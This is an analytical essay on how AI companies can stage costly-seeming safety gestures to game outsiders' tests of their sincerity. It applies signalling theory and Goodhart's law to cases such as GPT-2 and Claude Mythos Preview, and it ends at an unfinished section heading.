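# How AI labs can game known tests of their sincerity

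## What sincerity tests are and what counts as gaming them

When an artificial intelligence (AI) lab drops a public commitment, or gives something up and says it did so on principle, outsiders have to judge whether it acted from conviction or convenience, which can look much alike. A sincerity test is observable conduct that outsiders use to tell the two apart because it is more likely to come from a lab that believes and intends what it says than from one that does not.

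The labs are the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each has a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The labs write these policies and judge their own performance against them. Gallagher (2026), in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, considers this arrangement to be already breaking down. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a tracker that records changes to the labs' policies, and breaches of them, on a dashboard called Watchtower. Journalists also judge the labs, as do regulators, since laws in California and New York now require the labs to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Investors and employees do too, because their money or careers depend on whether the labs are sincere. Employees see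 more than the others, but none of these groups can inspect a lab's intentions, so they all rely on outward signs of them.

Three signs of sincerity matter most. The first is cost, as when a lab turns away revenue or delays a product for a principle. An insincere lab would seem to have no reason to do this. The second is consistency, meaning that the lab tells investors, regulators, recruits and the public compatible things. A speaker who tells each audience what it wants to hear will probably slip sooner or later. The third is a preannounced condition, meaning that the lab has said publicly what would make it pause, restrict or change course. Saying this before it knows how events will turn out makes it harder for the lab to invent a reason afterwards.

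People apply these tests to politicians, employers and each other, and often get the right answer. But labs know the tests as well as anyone does, so they can set out to produce the signs that outsiders trust.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The economist Charles Goodhart met a version of this problem at the Bank of England, as he recounts in his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997). The Bank asked him to find out whether the demand for money in Britain was predictable. The results, which the Bank published in 1970, suggested a fairly stable relationship, and the Bank used them as one argument for removing direct limits on bank lending. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down. Goodhart attributes much of this to the reform itself, because banks now competed hard for deposits by offering much better interest rates, which increased the broad measure of money that the Bank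 preferred to watch. A narrower measure remained predictable. Much the same happened in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its main indicator.

Goodhart turned the observation into a joke in a footnote for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. He wrote that a statistical regularity will collapse once a government relies on it for control. This became Goodhart's law, which most people now know in the looser form that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

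Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, stated a related law in the same decade. The more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. In one of Campbell's cases, from Texarkana, private contractors whose pay depended on disadvantaged children's gains in test scores taught the children the answers to items on the final test. For AI labs, the second half of the law suggests that a lab that earns credit for visible sacrifices may choose visible ones over useful ones.

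Goodhart's banks were not trying to fool anybody. The Texarkana contractors were gaming an examiner. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, give these differences names. They define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, under optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy that stands in for it, and they distinguish four mechanisms:

- **Regressional.** The proxy equals the goal plus some random error, so whoever selects for a high proxy also selects for a high error.
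- **Extremal.** The proxy tracked the goal over the ordinary range, and selection pushes into a range where it does not.
- **Causal.** The judge's own intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal.
- **Adversarial.** Another party, with goals of its own, acts on its knowledge of the measure.

The regressional kind does not require bad faith. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Similarly, a tracker that ranks labs by how much they have given up will tend to put at the top a lab whose sacrifice happened to look larger than it was, even if no lab knows about the ranking. How misleading the ranking is depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors do little damage, but that if extreme errors are common enough relative to extreme values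 of the goal, higher scores among the top scorers go with worse results. A single spectacular gesture is the kind of outlier that should raise this concern.

Discounting high scores partly corrects for statistical drift of this kind because the error is random. In the adversarial case, the lab chooses the error, so no fixed discount can correct for it.

Within the adversarial case, Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish a party that already had its own aims and exploits an existing measure from one whose aim is created by the reward. They call the second a cobra effect, after a (perhaps apocryphal) story in which British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Similarly, an AI lab may have wanted a principled reputation from the start, or it may have begun to care about its score only after a tracker published one.

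### A definition of gaming

A lab games a sincerity test when it produces a sign of sincerity because outsiders look for it, without having the belief or intention the sign is supposed to reveal.

Suppose a lab announces that it will hold back a finished model for three months and use the time to study how well the model can break into computer networks. The lab has no spare computing power to run the model for customers before then, its managers think the hacking risk is trivial, and they wrote the announcement because they expected trackers to count the delay as a sacrifice. This is gaming, even though both statements in the announcement are true. Four similar cases differ in some of these facts.

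If the lab secretly sold access to large customers during the three months, its announcement would be a lie. Lying can be a way to game a test, but the lab in the original example gamed the test without lying. A fact-checker could catch the secret sales but would find nothing false in the original announcement. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, observes that technology companies often stress a product's good result on one metric and leave out poor results on related ones, which misleads without being untrue, and that people mostly accept this as ordinary business.

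Suppose a lab attributes a delay to a shortage of computing power, and a journalist reports it as caution anyway. The delay looks like a sign of conviction that the lab lacks, but the lab did not stage it. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of targets in the English health service, defines gaming as "reactive subversion". Conduct that would have been the same with nobody watching is not a reaction to the test, so it is not gaming, even if it earns the lab flattering coverage.

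*The managers begin the study for show, the results alarm them, and they extend the delay.* Here the test has produced the sincerity it was meant to detect. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) formally distinguishes gaming from improvement for classifiers, the decision rules that employers and lenders use to sort applicants. An applicant who responds to the rule is gaming it if her response changes the rule's decision but not her underlying quality, and improving if it changes both. In the paper's example, a software company favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, the rule rewards improvement. If good engineers merely tend to contribute, an applicant can contribute more without getting better at the job.

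Sacrifices seem to result from conviction more than they produce it, so most of the pressure on labs to make them will probably change their sacrifices without changing their conviction. Some of the pressure could change both. Miller and colleagues construct a case in which people are judged only by a by-product of quality but improve their quality anyway, because raising both is easier than raising the by-product alone. Similarly, a lab that has to answer safety questions in public every month might find it easiest to employ people who care about the answers.

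Improvement and gaming can also happen at the same time, so evidence of one doesn't rule out the other. In the early 2000s England published "star ratings" of its hospitals that put managers' jobs at risk, while Wales did not. According to LSE, where Bevan carried on this research, hospital waiting times had fallen in England by 2002 and risen in Wales, but colleagues' work suggested that English hospitals and ambulance services were gaming their ratings.

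In one respect, this report uses "gaming" more narrowly than the literature on classifiers does. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) counts cosmetic editing of a résumé as manipulation even when the applicant is well qualified. A lab that means what it says and times its announcement for the evening news is doing something similar, but it is not gaming a sincerity test, because the announcement is still a sign of real conviction.

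*The managers come to believe their own announcement.* They presented the delay as a precaution and now remember caution as the reason, though they would have launched as soon as the computers allowed. They are deceiving themselves rather than gaming the test, because they do hold the belief the sign is supposed to indicate. But they came to hold it by pretending to, and they may well drop it the first time they have to give something up for it. Self-deception is also harder to expose than a deliberately staged sacrifice, because it leaves no memo that could leak.

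The conditions for self-deception exist. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, said the framework created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe that the lab made unreasonable calls under this pressure. He may be right, but an honest person would also say this if the pressure had slightly distorted everyone's judgement, including his own.

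A tracker that records only "lab delayed model" would score all five labs the same. Bevan and Hood describe the equivalent problem for a health ministry. A hospital that reports meeting its targets may be doing well, but it may also have neglected whatever the ministry does not measure, met the targets in ways that defeat their purpose, or manipulated the data. The ministry cannot tell which unless it knows what sort of people it is dealing with. Bevan and Hood describe four sorts: "saints", who volunteer their own failures; "honest triers", who neither volunteer nor conceal them; "reactive gamers", who broadly share the ministry's goals but game the targets when they have reason and opportunity; and "rational maniacs", who reject the goals and manipulate data to hide what they are doing.

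Reactive gamers are probably the most useful of these for thinking about labs. During the 2005 British election campaign, a voter told Prime Minister Tony Blair that many family doctors' practices would not book appointments more than 48 hours ahead, because they had a target to see patients within that time. The doctors presumably still wanted their patients well. A lab can likewise care a good deal about safety and still game a test of whether it cares. Bevan and Hood add that honest organisations may become reactive gamers as they learn the disadvantages of not gaming.

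### Why sincerity is harder to attribute to an organisation

Whether a person means what she says is a clear question, even if it is hard to answer. The question is less clear for a lab, because a lab has no single mind. Its founders, researchers, sales staff and board may hold different views about the same commitment, and a published statement may match none of them exactly.

Goodhart's memoir has an example of how this happens. The Bank of England's public statements on monetary targets went through many drafts, partly to reconcile Goodhart's views with those of Christopher Dow, the Bank's chief economist, who was much more sceptical of targets. The final statements gave the Bank's position, but quite possibly nobody there believed exactly what they said. Goodhart also had the job of explaining the views of the Bank and outside economists to each other. His colleagues took him for something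 like the resident Monetarist, while Monetarists outside the Bank thought he was an unreconstructed Keynesian. An observer who compared these impressions would have found an inconsistency, but would have been wrong to infer bad faith from it.

Rosenstock argues that AI companies' ethical pledges may honestly report what their writers intend and still be useless as a guide to what the companies will do. Rosenstock also warns against treating every signal as an expression of intent, because anyone who then questions what a signal means appears to be accusing the sender of dishonesty.

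An abandoned commitment does not by itself show that the people who made it were insincere, because they may have left the lab, lost the argument, or changed their minds for good reasons. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic abandoned its core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. The people with the final say may also work outside the lab. Gallagher cites a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that even a company that starts out motivated by safety comes under pressure to maximise profit, because it depends on investors and suppliers of computing power to stay at the frontier.

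It seems best to treat an organisation's sincerity as a matter of degree. A lab is sincere about a commitment to the extent that the people with the power to carry it out believe in it and intend to act on it, and that the lab's procedures would keep the commitment in force despite disagreement, expense or a change of management. By this definition, a lab can become insincere without anyone changing their mind, for example if the one executive who was prepared to stop a launch leaves.

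## How a test loses information once labs know it

Suppose 80% of sincere labs and 20% of insincere labs pass a sincerity test, and an outsider thinks a lab is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. Out of 100 labs of each kind, 80 sincere and 20 insincere labs will pass. Since 80 of the 100 labs that pass are sincere, a pass should raise the outsider's confidence that a lab is sincere from 50% to 80%.

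This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. The odds that a lab is sincere after it passes the test equal the odds before the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often sincere labs pass as insincere ones. Here the ratio is 80/20, or 4, so even odds become 4 to 1. An outsider who started with odds of 1 to 4 that the lab was sincere would end up at even odds.

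Now suppose a tracker publishes the test. Insincere labs learn what counts, and 60% of them pass. If sincere labs carry on as before, 80 of every 140 labs that pass are sincere, so a pass raises confidence only to 57%. Sincere labs can also learn what counts. Some of them used to fail because they hadn't announced what they were doing, which is easy to fix. If 95% of them now pass, a pass still raises confidence only to 61%. But a failure now lowers it to 11%, because only 5 of the 45 labs that fail are sincere.

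| Situation | Sincere labs that pass | Insincere labs that pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs do not know the test | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Insincere labs adapt | 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% | 60% |
| All labs adapt | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% | 67.5% |

The last column shows how often an outsider would be right if they called every lab that passed sincere and every lab that failed insincere. An outsider who has not noticed that labs have adapted makes a further mistake by still assuming that a lab that passes has an 80% chance of being sincere.

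When a test is well known and easy to pass, failing it is therefore stronger evidence than passing it. Publishing a safety framework is probably such a test, now that every leading lab has one. A tracker learns little from a lab having a framework, but would learn a good deal if a lab withdrew one that no law required.

The 11% figure holds only if sincere labs almost never fail, but a sincere lab might fail because it is short of staff or thinks the test is silly. If 15% of sincere labs failed for such reasons, a failure would lower confidence only to 27%.

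### When a gesture stops separating sincere labs from insincere ones

An insincere lab that knows a test will pass it only if it finds passing worth the expense. The economist Michael Spence worked out when passing a test is worthwhile in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using the example of employers and job applicants.

In Spence's example, some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others 2. The employer cannot tell them apart before hiring them but can see how much education they have. An amount y of education costs the less productive applicants y, in money and effort, and the more productive ones only y/2. Education does not make anyone better at the job. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least an amount y* of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive applicants will not get that much education if 2 − y* is less than 1, that is, if y* is above 1. The more productive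 ones will get it if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, that is, if y* is below 2.

If the requirement is between 1 and 2, the two groups behave differently and their education reveals their productivity perfectly. Economists call this a separating equilibrium. In a pooling equilibrium, both groups do the same thing, so an employer learns nothing about their productivity from their education. The reward for appearing productive is 1, the difference between the two wages. Spence's condition for separation is therefore that meeting the requirement costs a productive applicant less than this reward and an unproductive applicant more.

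The same condition applies to a lab's gesture. Suppose that withholding a model costs a sincere lab 2 and an insincere lab 10, in some common unit. The sincere lab's cost is lower because it wants the extra safety anyway, which makes up for most of the lost revenue. If a reputation for sincerity is worth 6 to either lab, the sincere lab gains 4 by withholding the model and the insincere lab would lose 4, so only the sincere lab withholds it. If the reward rises to 15, the sincere lab gains 13 and the insincere lab gains 5, so both withhold their models. Neither the costs nor the labs' sincerity has changed, but outsiders can no longer use the gesture to tell the labs apart.

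The loss would probably be more gradual than this, because a reputation is worth less when outsiders are only half convinced. Suppose the reward is 15 multiplied by the probability that outsiders assign to the lab's sincerity, and that they start from 50%. If every insincere lab made the gesture, outsiders would stay at 50% and the gesture would earn 7.5, less than the 10 it costs an insincere lab. If no insincere lab made it, the gesture would earn 15, so they would all want to make it. The balance is reached when half of them do. Two thirds of the labs making the gesture are then sincere, so it earns exactly 10. If the full reward were 16, 60% of insincere labs would make the gesture, and at 20 all of them would. This small extension of Spence's reasoning shows how a pass rate like the 60% in the table could result from what insincere labs stand to gain.

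A lab's reward for looking sincere can rise quickly. When a lab is about to sell shares to the public, a reputation for caution raises the value of the whole company if investors fear scandals or regulation. Credibility is also more valuable to a lab competing for a small number of top researchers if many of them care about safety. Politics can raise the reward too, since legislators presumably listen more to a lab they regard as honest, and one gesture can impress investors, researchers and legislators at once.

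Withholding a model years before a share sale, when few people outside the field are paying attention, is therefore better evidence of sincerity than withholding one the month before. The later date doesn't prove bad faith, though, because a sincere lab may happen to develop a dangerous model just before the sale and have to withhold it then.

Spence describes two relevant kinds of pooling. In one, everyone acquires the signal. If the education requirement is cheap enough, even the less productive applicants meet it, because employers assume that anyone who doesn't is less productive. With equal numbers in the two groups, an applicant who meets the requirement earns the average wage of 1.5 and one who does not earns 1, so everyone will meet any requirement that costs the less productive applicants under 0.5. Such a requirement can last indefinitely while giving employers no information. The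 floor discussed earlier works the same way when every lab is on it.

In the other kind of pooling, nobody acquires the signal. Employers demand so much education that no applicant finds it worthwhile, so employers never see evidence that could correct their expectations. Outsiders who are very cynical about labs could produce the same result. If they decide that only closing down would show that a lab takes the dangers seriously, labs get no credit for smaller sacrifices. Even fairly sincere labs then have less reason to make them, and the cynics take the lack of sacrifices as confirmation of their view.

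Spence adds that there must be signals in the right range of costs. If education comes only in amounts of 1 and 3, the smaller amount costs too little to distinguish the groups and the larger one costs too much for anyone to choose it. Labs may often face a similar choice. Signing a pledge costs a lab almost nothing, while abandoning its best model might ruin it. There may be few gestures in between that a sincere lab could bear to make and an insincere one could not.

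### Muddled information

Spence calls it a critical assumption that sending the signal is less of a burden for those who have the quality it is supposed to reveal. This is doubtful for labs. A rich, insincere lab might bear a three-month delay more easily than a poor, sincere one, and a lab with a good press office will get more credit for the same delay.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, study what happens when people differ in two ways that an observer can see only in combination. One is the natural action, which is what somebody would do if nobody were drawing conclusions from it. The other is gaming ability, which is how easily they can do more than that. For a lab, the natural action is roughly the sacrifice it would make for safety in private. In slides on related work, Frankel and Kartik (2020) count skill at manipulation, the private gain from a better result,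 and willingness to cheat as parts of gaming ability. A lab can therefore have high gaming ability because it has clever publicists, a large share sale coming up, or few scruples.

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, use a simple formula for the action that observers see:

x = η + mβγ

Here x is the visible action, η is the natural action, γ is the gaming ability, and β is the weight observers give to the action. The factor m is larger when the action is easier to manipulate or the stakes are higher.

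Suppose Lab A would give up 6 units of revenue for safety in private and has a gaming ability of 1, while Lab B would give up only 2 but has a gaming ability of 3. When mβ equals 1, Lab A gives up 7 and Lab B gives up 5, so a tracker that ranks them by their sacrifices gets the order right. When mβ equals 3, Lab A gives up 9 and Lab B gives up 11. Both labs now give up more, but the tracker wrongly ranks Lab B first.

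The formula also gives the share of the variation in labs' sacrifices that comes from conviction. This calculation assumes that conviction and gaming ability vary equally and are unrelated, and that observers give the visible sacrifice exactly the weight it deserves as evidence. If m is 2, observers give it a weight of 0.5, and half of the variation reflects conviction. If m is 10, the weight falls to 0.2, and only a fifth of the variation reflects conviction, while the rest reflects gaming ability. The sacrifice therefore becomes a worse sign of conviction as m rises, even though observers discount it correctly. When m is 10, a large sacrifice is still some evidence of conviction, but it is mostly evidence that the lab is good at gaming the test.

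*Muddled Information* shows that when the stakes are higher, actions reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural actions. It also shows that an action can become less informative to its existing observers when more people can see it. Suppose only safety researchers used to notice whether a lab delayed a model, and they used this to decide where to work. Once investors and legislators start watching too, the lab has more to gain from a delay, so the researchers learn less from it, even though nobody has hidden anything from them.

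There is some evidence that this does not always hold. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2023) tested the idea on Brazil's national school examination, the ENEM. Federal universities began using the exam for admissions at different times between 2009 and 2017, so some students took it as a measure of their school's performance, with little at stake for themselves, while others took the same exam to get into the best universities in their area. Higher stakes widened the gap in average scores between private and public schools by roughly 10%, as one would expect if richer students had better coaching. But the scores also predicted more accurately who would stay at university and graduate, with correlations roughly 10 to 30% higher.

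The explanation seems to be that the ability to game the exam was itself useful to know about. Students who prepared hard learned a broad range of skills, and the ability to prepare hard is an advantage at university. A regulator might similarly learn something from a lab's well-staged gesture about whether the lab is competent enough to carry out a complicated commitment, but an outsider probably wouldn't learn whether it intends to.

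Making a test somewhat harder to game may not solve the problem, because people will then trust it more. Gans and Kominers, in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, find that partly cleaning up a metric can increase gaming in markets where prices depend on evaluations. This happens when gaming initially causes most of the variation in the metric, because trust in the metric then grows faster than its exposure to gaming shrinks. The effect does not occur where evaluations only decide who gets a fixed number of places. Investors pricing a lab's shares are in the first situation, while a government choosing two labs for a contract is closer to the second.

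### What happens as suspicion grows

Outsiders watch labs for years and can withdraw their trust along the way. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2021) models this kind of relationship between an investor and a startup. Only the startup knows whether it is worth financing. The investor watches a noisy measure of performance, such as growth in subscriptions. The measure tends to rise at a steady rate if the startup is good, but if the startup is bad, it tends to rise only when the startup secretly pays to boost it. The investor gets chances to pull out at random intervals, and wants to do so only if the startup is bad.

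The investor pulls out once the probability that the startup is bad passes a cutoff. A bad startup that cares little about the future never boosts its performance, because boosting costs money now and only pays off later. A more patient one boosts when its reputation is middling, since it has little to fear with a very good reputation and gives up once its reputation is very bad. In an example that Ekmekci and colleagues plot, boosting begins when the investor thinks the startup is about 20% likely to be bad, peaks at the cutoff of about 57%, and stops at about 63%.

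As a result, a startup's performance can improve because it is in trouble. When suspicion first grows, expected performance falls because the startup is more likely to be bad. Expected performance rises again near the cutoff, where a bad startup tries hardest to look good, and drops beyond it. If the investor gets frequent chances to pull out, this pattern appears whenever a bad startup boosts its performance at all, so expected performance spikes just before the investor pulls out.

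Ekmekci and colleagues think this is consistent with some famous corporate failures. Luckin Coffee, a Chinese coffee chain, reported selling 470% more items in the third quarter of 2019 than a year earlier. Its share price fell by 75% the following April, after it was suspected of making up sales figures and then admitted it. Theranos, a blood-testing company, claimed annual revenues of $100 million in 2014, when the real figure was about $100,000.

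If labs behave like the startups in the model, they will make the most gestures when investors, regulators or their own staff are close to losing patience with them. A sudden burst of gestures doesn't show that a lab is insincere, though. In the model, performing better than the investor expected always improves a startup's reputation, because a bad startup never imitates a good one completely, but the improvement is smaller at the cutoff. So a lab that announces new precautions in the middle of a scandal deserves some credit for them, but less than it would have earned in a quiet year. A sincere lab might also respond to fair criticism by doing more, a possibility the model leaves out because its good startups perform the same way whatever people think of them.

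In the model, a more precise measure of performance may not help the investor, because the startup reacts to it. A very precise measure would expose a bad startup almost immediately if it stopped boosting, so it boosts nearly all the time, and its results look almost the same as a good startup's. If the investor can act quickly, an almost perfect measure leaves her about as badly off as having no measure at all, and she would do better with a moderately noisy one. If she can act only rarely, the bad startup has less reason to keep boosting, and greater precision does expose it.

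Patience can be just as damaging. When the investor and the startup both become extremely patient, at comparable rates, the investor learns nothing useful, because a bad startup will keep paying for the boost to preserve a relationship it expects to last. This is worrying because many labs expect their largest profits years from now.

None of this is a good argument for letting labs keep secrets. In the model, transparency means the precision of the performance measure, and the boosting stays hidden however precise the measure becomes. A rule requiring labs to report exactly how many safety evaluations they ran would increase transparency in this sense, whereas a leaked memo showing that a lab ran half of its evaluations to impress a regulator would expose the boosting itself.

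### How labs differ from applicants and startups

In Spence's model, employers hire one wave of applicants after another and eventually learn how productive each person is, so they can correct their mistakes. Outsiders seldom find out for certain whether an AI lab was sincere, so evaluators have to guess the pass rates in the table above. Even if they did find out, there are too few leading labs to estimate those rates well. If five insincere labs took a test and two passed, that result would be about equally likely whether the true pass rate was 20% or 60%. A test might stop working years before anyone had good statistical evidence of it.

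The models also assume that everyone correctly anticipates how everyone else will behave. This is more plausible for a decades-old labour market than for a test that a tracker invented recently. Outsiders may keep trusting a sign after labs have learned to produce it, or may stop trusting it before any lab has tried to.

Spence says his model is about people who appear in the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. Labs appear often, which could make their gestures more reliable than the model implies, because a lab that outsiders catch faking one gesture will get less credit for the next. That threat gives an insincere lab more to lose by making a gesture, perhaps enough to outweigh the reward. But the threat works only if someone is likely to catch the lab, and an insincere gesture may not involve a lie that anyone could find. A long future also raises the reward,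 since a lab can use a good reputation for years. I doubt there is a general answer to which effect is larger.

Outsiders also cannot rely on the truth coming out in time. *Keeping in the Dark with Hard Evidence* (Bird and Frug, 2025) analyses a decision-maker whose regular information comes through an agent who may report only verifiable evidence. It identifies a condition that ensures the decision-maker will learn the truth in the long run. Without that condition, even a long series of true reports may not be enough. Rosenstock describes how deception can also survive repeated dealings if it is small and gradual. Customers soon notice if a five-kilogram bag of rice weighs two kilograms, but they are slower to notice a packet that shrinks a little every year. A lab can similarly use words such as "pause" and "safeguard" to mean slightly less each time.

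AI labs' situation differs from Ekmekci and colleagues' model in three ways. The investor in the model can end the relationship on her own, but a lab has many audiences, and most of them can't. The investor cares about the startup's performance only as evidence of whether it is good, while a lab's audiences may also value its gestures for their own sake. Withholding a dangerous AI system, for example, can protect people whatever the lab's reasons. The startup is also permanently good or bad, while a lab's convictions can change with its management.

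Most labs probably have mixed motives, so dividing them into two types is too crude. Suppose five labs would make the same gesture only for a reward above 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 respectively, with the most committed lab needing the least. If the reward is 5, only the two most committed labs make the gesture. If it is 9, four of them do. The gesture therefore shows only that a lab's conviction is above some minimum, which falls as the reward rises. Refusing becomes more informative as the reward rises. A lab that refuses when the reward is 5 could be any of the three least committed, but one that still refuses at 9 must be the least committed of all.

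## Costly gestures and how to work out their real cost

The calculations so far depend on knowing what a gesture costs, but outsiders usually know only what a lab appears to give up. A lab that withholds a model may talk about the sales it is losing, but has little reason to mention that it lacked the computers to serve those customers, or that the announcement attracted new ones.

### Four kinds of costly signal

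Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote *Decoding Intentions* (2023) for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. The report takes research on how governments convince each other of their intentions and applies it to AI. It defines a costly signal as a statement or action that the sender can't back down from without harm to its political standing, reputation or finances, and describes four kinds.

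A sender *ties its hands* by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. A lab does this when it promises not to release any model that fails certain safety tests. The lab loses nothing by making the promise, and loses something only if it breaks the promise and somebody punishes it. The punishment may be mild. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*, its annualised revenue (a year's revenue at the current rate) rose from roughly $14 billion that month to $47 billion a few months later. Other things drove that growth, but customers evidently didn't punish the company much.

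A sender pays a *sunk cost* at the start and cannot get the money back, as when a lab donates to security volunteers. *Instalment costs* come later, often repeatedly. A lab that lets outside evaluators work in its offices gives up some staff time and secrecy every month, and observers have to keep checking that it still lets them in.

*Reducible costs* are payments that the sender makes up front but can recover over time, depending on what it does next. CSET's examples include investment in interpretable AI models. A lab that hires researchers to study how its models work internally pays their salaries now, but their work may later help it build better products, in which case the research will have been an ordinary investment.

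A lab can recover any of the four kinds of cost, although Imbrie, Daniels and Toner treat recovery as the special feature of reducible costs. A donation or a resident evaluator, for example, can be good advertising. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that some signals are unintentional, and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. A government might see a withheld model as a lost market, while the lab sees computers freed for other uses.

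### Three early gestures

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger and larger versions over the following months, and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI did not yet sell access to its models, so it gave up almost no revenue. It lost some goodwill among researchers, who expected it to share its work, but headlines about a program too dangerous to release made OpenAI famous outside the field.

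OpenAI may have been rehearsing for the day when its models would be dangerous, and a rehearsal is supposed to require little sacrifice, or it may have wanted the headlines. Either way, OpenAI gave up so little by staging the release that a lab with no interest in safety could have done the same.

*Decoding Intentions* discusses two later cases. In one, Anthropic trained the first version of its main model, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, but did not begin to offer it to the public until 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner class the delay as an instalment cost because Anthropic gave up future revenue without a plan to win it back. They think it showed that Anthropic was willing to avoid the kind of frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to provoke. But they add that hardly anyone noticed, since Anthropic explained the delay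 in the middle of a long document on its website.

The other case is the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023. A system card describes a model's risks and the tests its developers ran. Researchers liked this one, but Imbrie, Daniels and Toner judge that it did less to persuade a wider audience of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the blockbuster launch of ChatGPT about four months earlier overshadowed it. Labs evidently care how outsiders read their gestures. *The New York Times* later reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained to Toner, who was then on the company's board, that the report she co-wrote seemed to criticise OpenAI while praising Anthropic.

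The Claude delay is better evidence of sincerity than the GPT-2 release because it was more obscure. A lab that wanted credit for a sacrifice would be unlikely to have put the explanation where few people would see it. It is less clear how much Anthropic sacrificed. ChatGPT's success surprised almost everybody, so in 2022 Anthropic may not have thought it was giving up much. Anthropic has also presumably gained from journalists retelling the story many times since, but it could not have counted on that when it decided to delay.

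### Net cost

The net cost of a gesture is the difference between two amounts:

net cost = value of the best option the lab really had − value of what it got after making the gesture

The real cost of a gesture is what the lab loses by making it minus what it gains, counting sales, investment, recruits, publicity and political favour in both amounts. Suppose a lab says that withholding a model for three months will cost it $500 million in sales, but it has only enough computing power to make $200 million of those sales. It uses the same computers to run older models, which earn $150 million, and the publicity brings in new contracts worth $40 million. The net cost is $200 million − $150 million − $40 million = $10 million, or 2% of the figure it announced.

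A gesture is staged if outsiders can see the sacrifice but can't see the gain that offsets it, or can't see that the lab never really had the option it gave up. In the example, outsiders can't see that the lab could not have made $300 million of the sales it talks about, or that it recovered most of the rest.

Delay can also make a sacrifice look larger than it is. If customers wait three months to spend their $500 million, and having money earlier is worth 20% a year to the lab, the delay costs it about $22 million. But a leading AI model may be ahead of its rivals for only a few months, and a lab that misses those months may lose the sales for good. The real cost therefore depends heavily on whether a competitor had a similar model ready.

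Other people may bear part of the loss. When a lab withholds a model that is good at finding software flaws, a hospital that could have used it to check its systems stays exposed for longer. Outsiders may count this harm as part of the lab's sacrifice, though the lab doesn't bear it.

Reputation is the hardest gain to measure, because investors, recruits and officials who favour a lab for its reputation don't have to say why. Even the lab may not know how much it has gained.

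Spence's condition for separating sincere from insincere senders depends on what the gesture would cost an insincere lab, so an evaluator calculating net cost should leave out any satisfaction the lab gets from making the world safer. The evaluator should include lawsuits and scandals that the lab avoids, because an insincere lab wants to avoid those too. The evaluator should also use the costs and gains that the lab expected when it acted, because a lab that unexpectedly loses a billion dollars has not shown that it was willing to lose that much.

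If a gesture had a low net cost, an insincere lab could have made it too, but that doesn't prove that the lab that made it was insincere. A sincere lab also prefers to do the right thing cheaply, and would be foolish to turn down good publicity for it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It offered the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers found them, and did not plan to make it generally available.

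According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the eleven outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free usage ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of text by which labs charge).

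Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, but its partners would eventually pay to use it, and they included some of the richest companies in the world.

At the announced prices, the $100 million would buy 800 billion tokens of output, which is a lot of help for people looking for software flaws. But it was less than three days of Anthropic's revenue, even at February's rate. The true cost to Anthropic was probably lower than $100 million, because list prices include a profit margin, unless computers were so scarce that Anthropic could have sold the same computing time to someone else at full price.

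Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that it decided against general release because of the large increase in capabilities. A commenter in the online discussion *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* quotes another passage of the card, which says the decision did not stem from the requirements of Anthropic's safety framework. This makes the gesture look more generous, since none of Anthropic's published rules forced it to withhold the model, but it also let Anthropic decide by itself when to stop withholding it.

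#### Did Anthropic have the computers?

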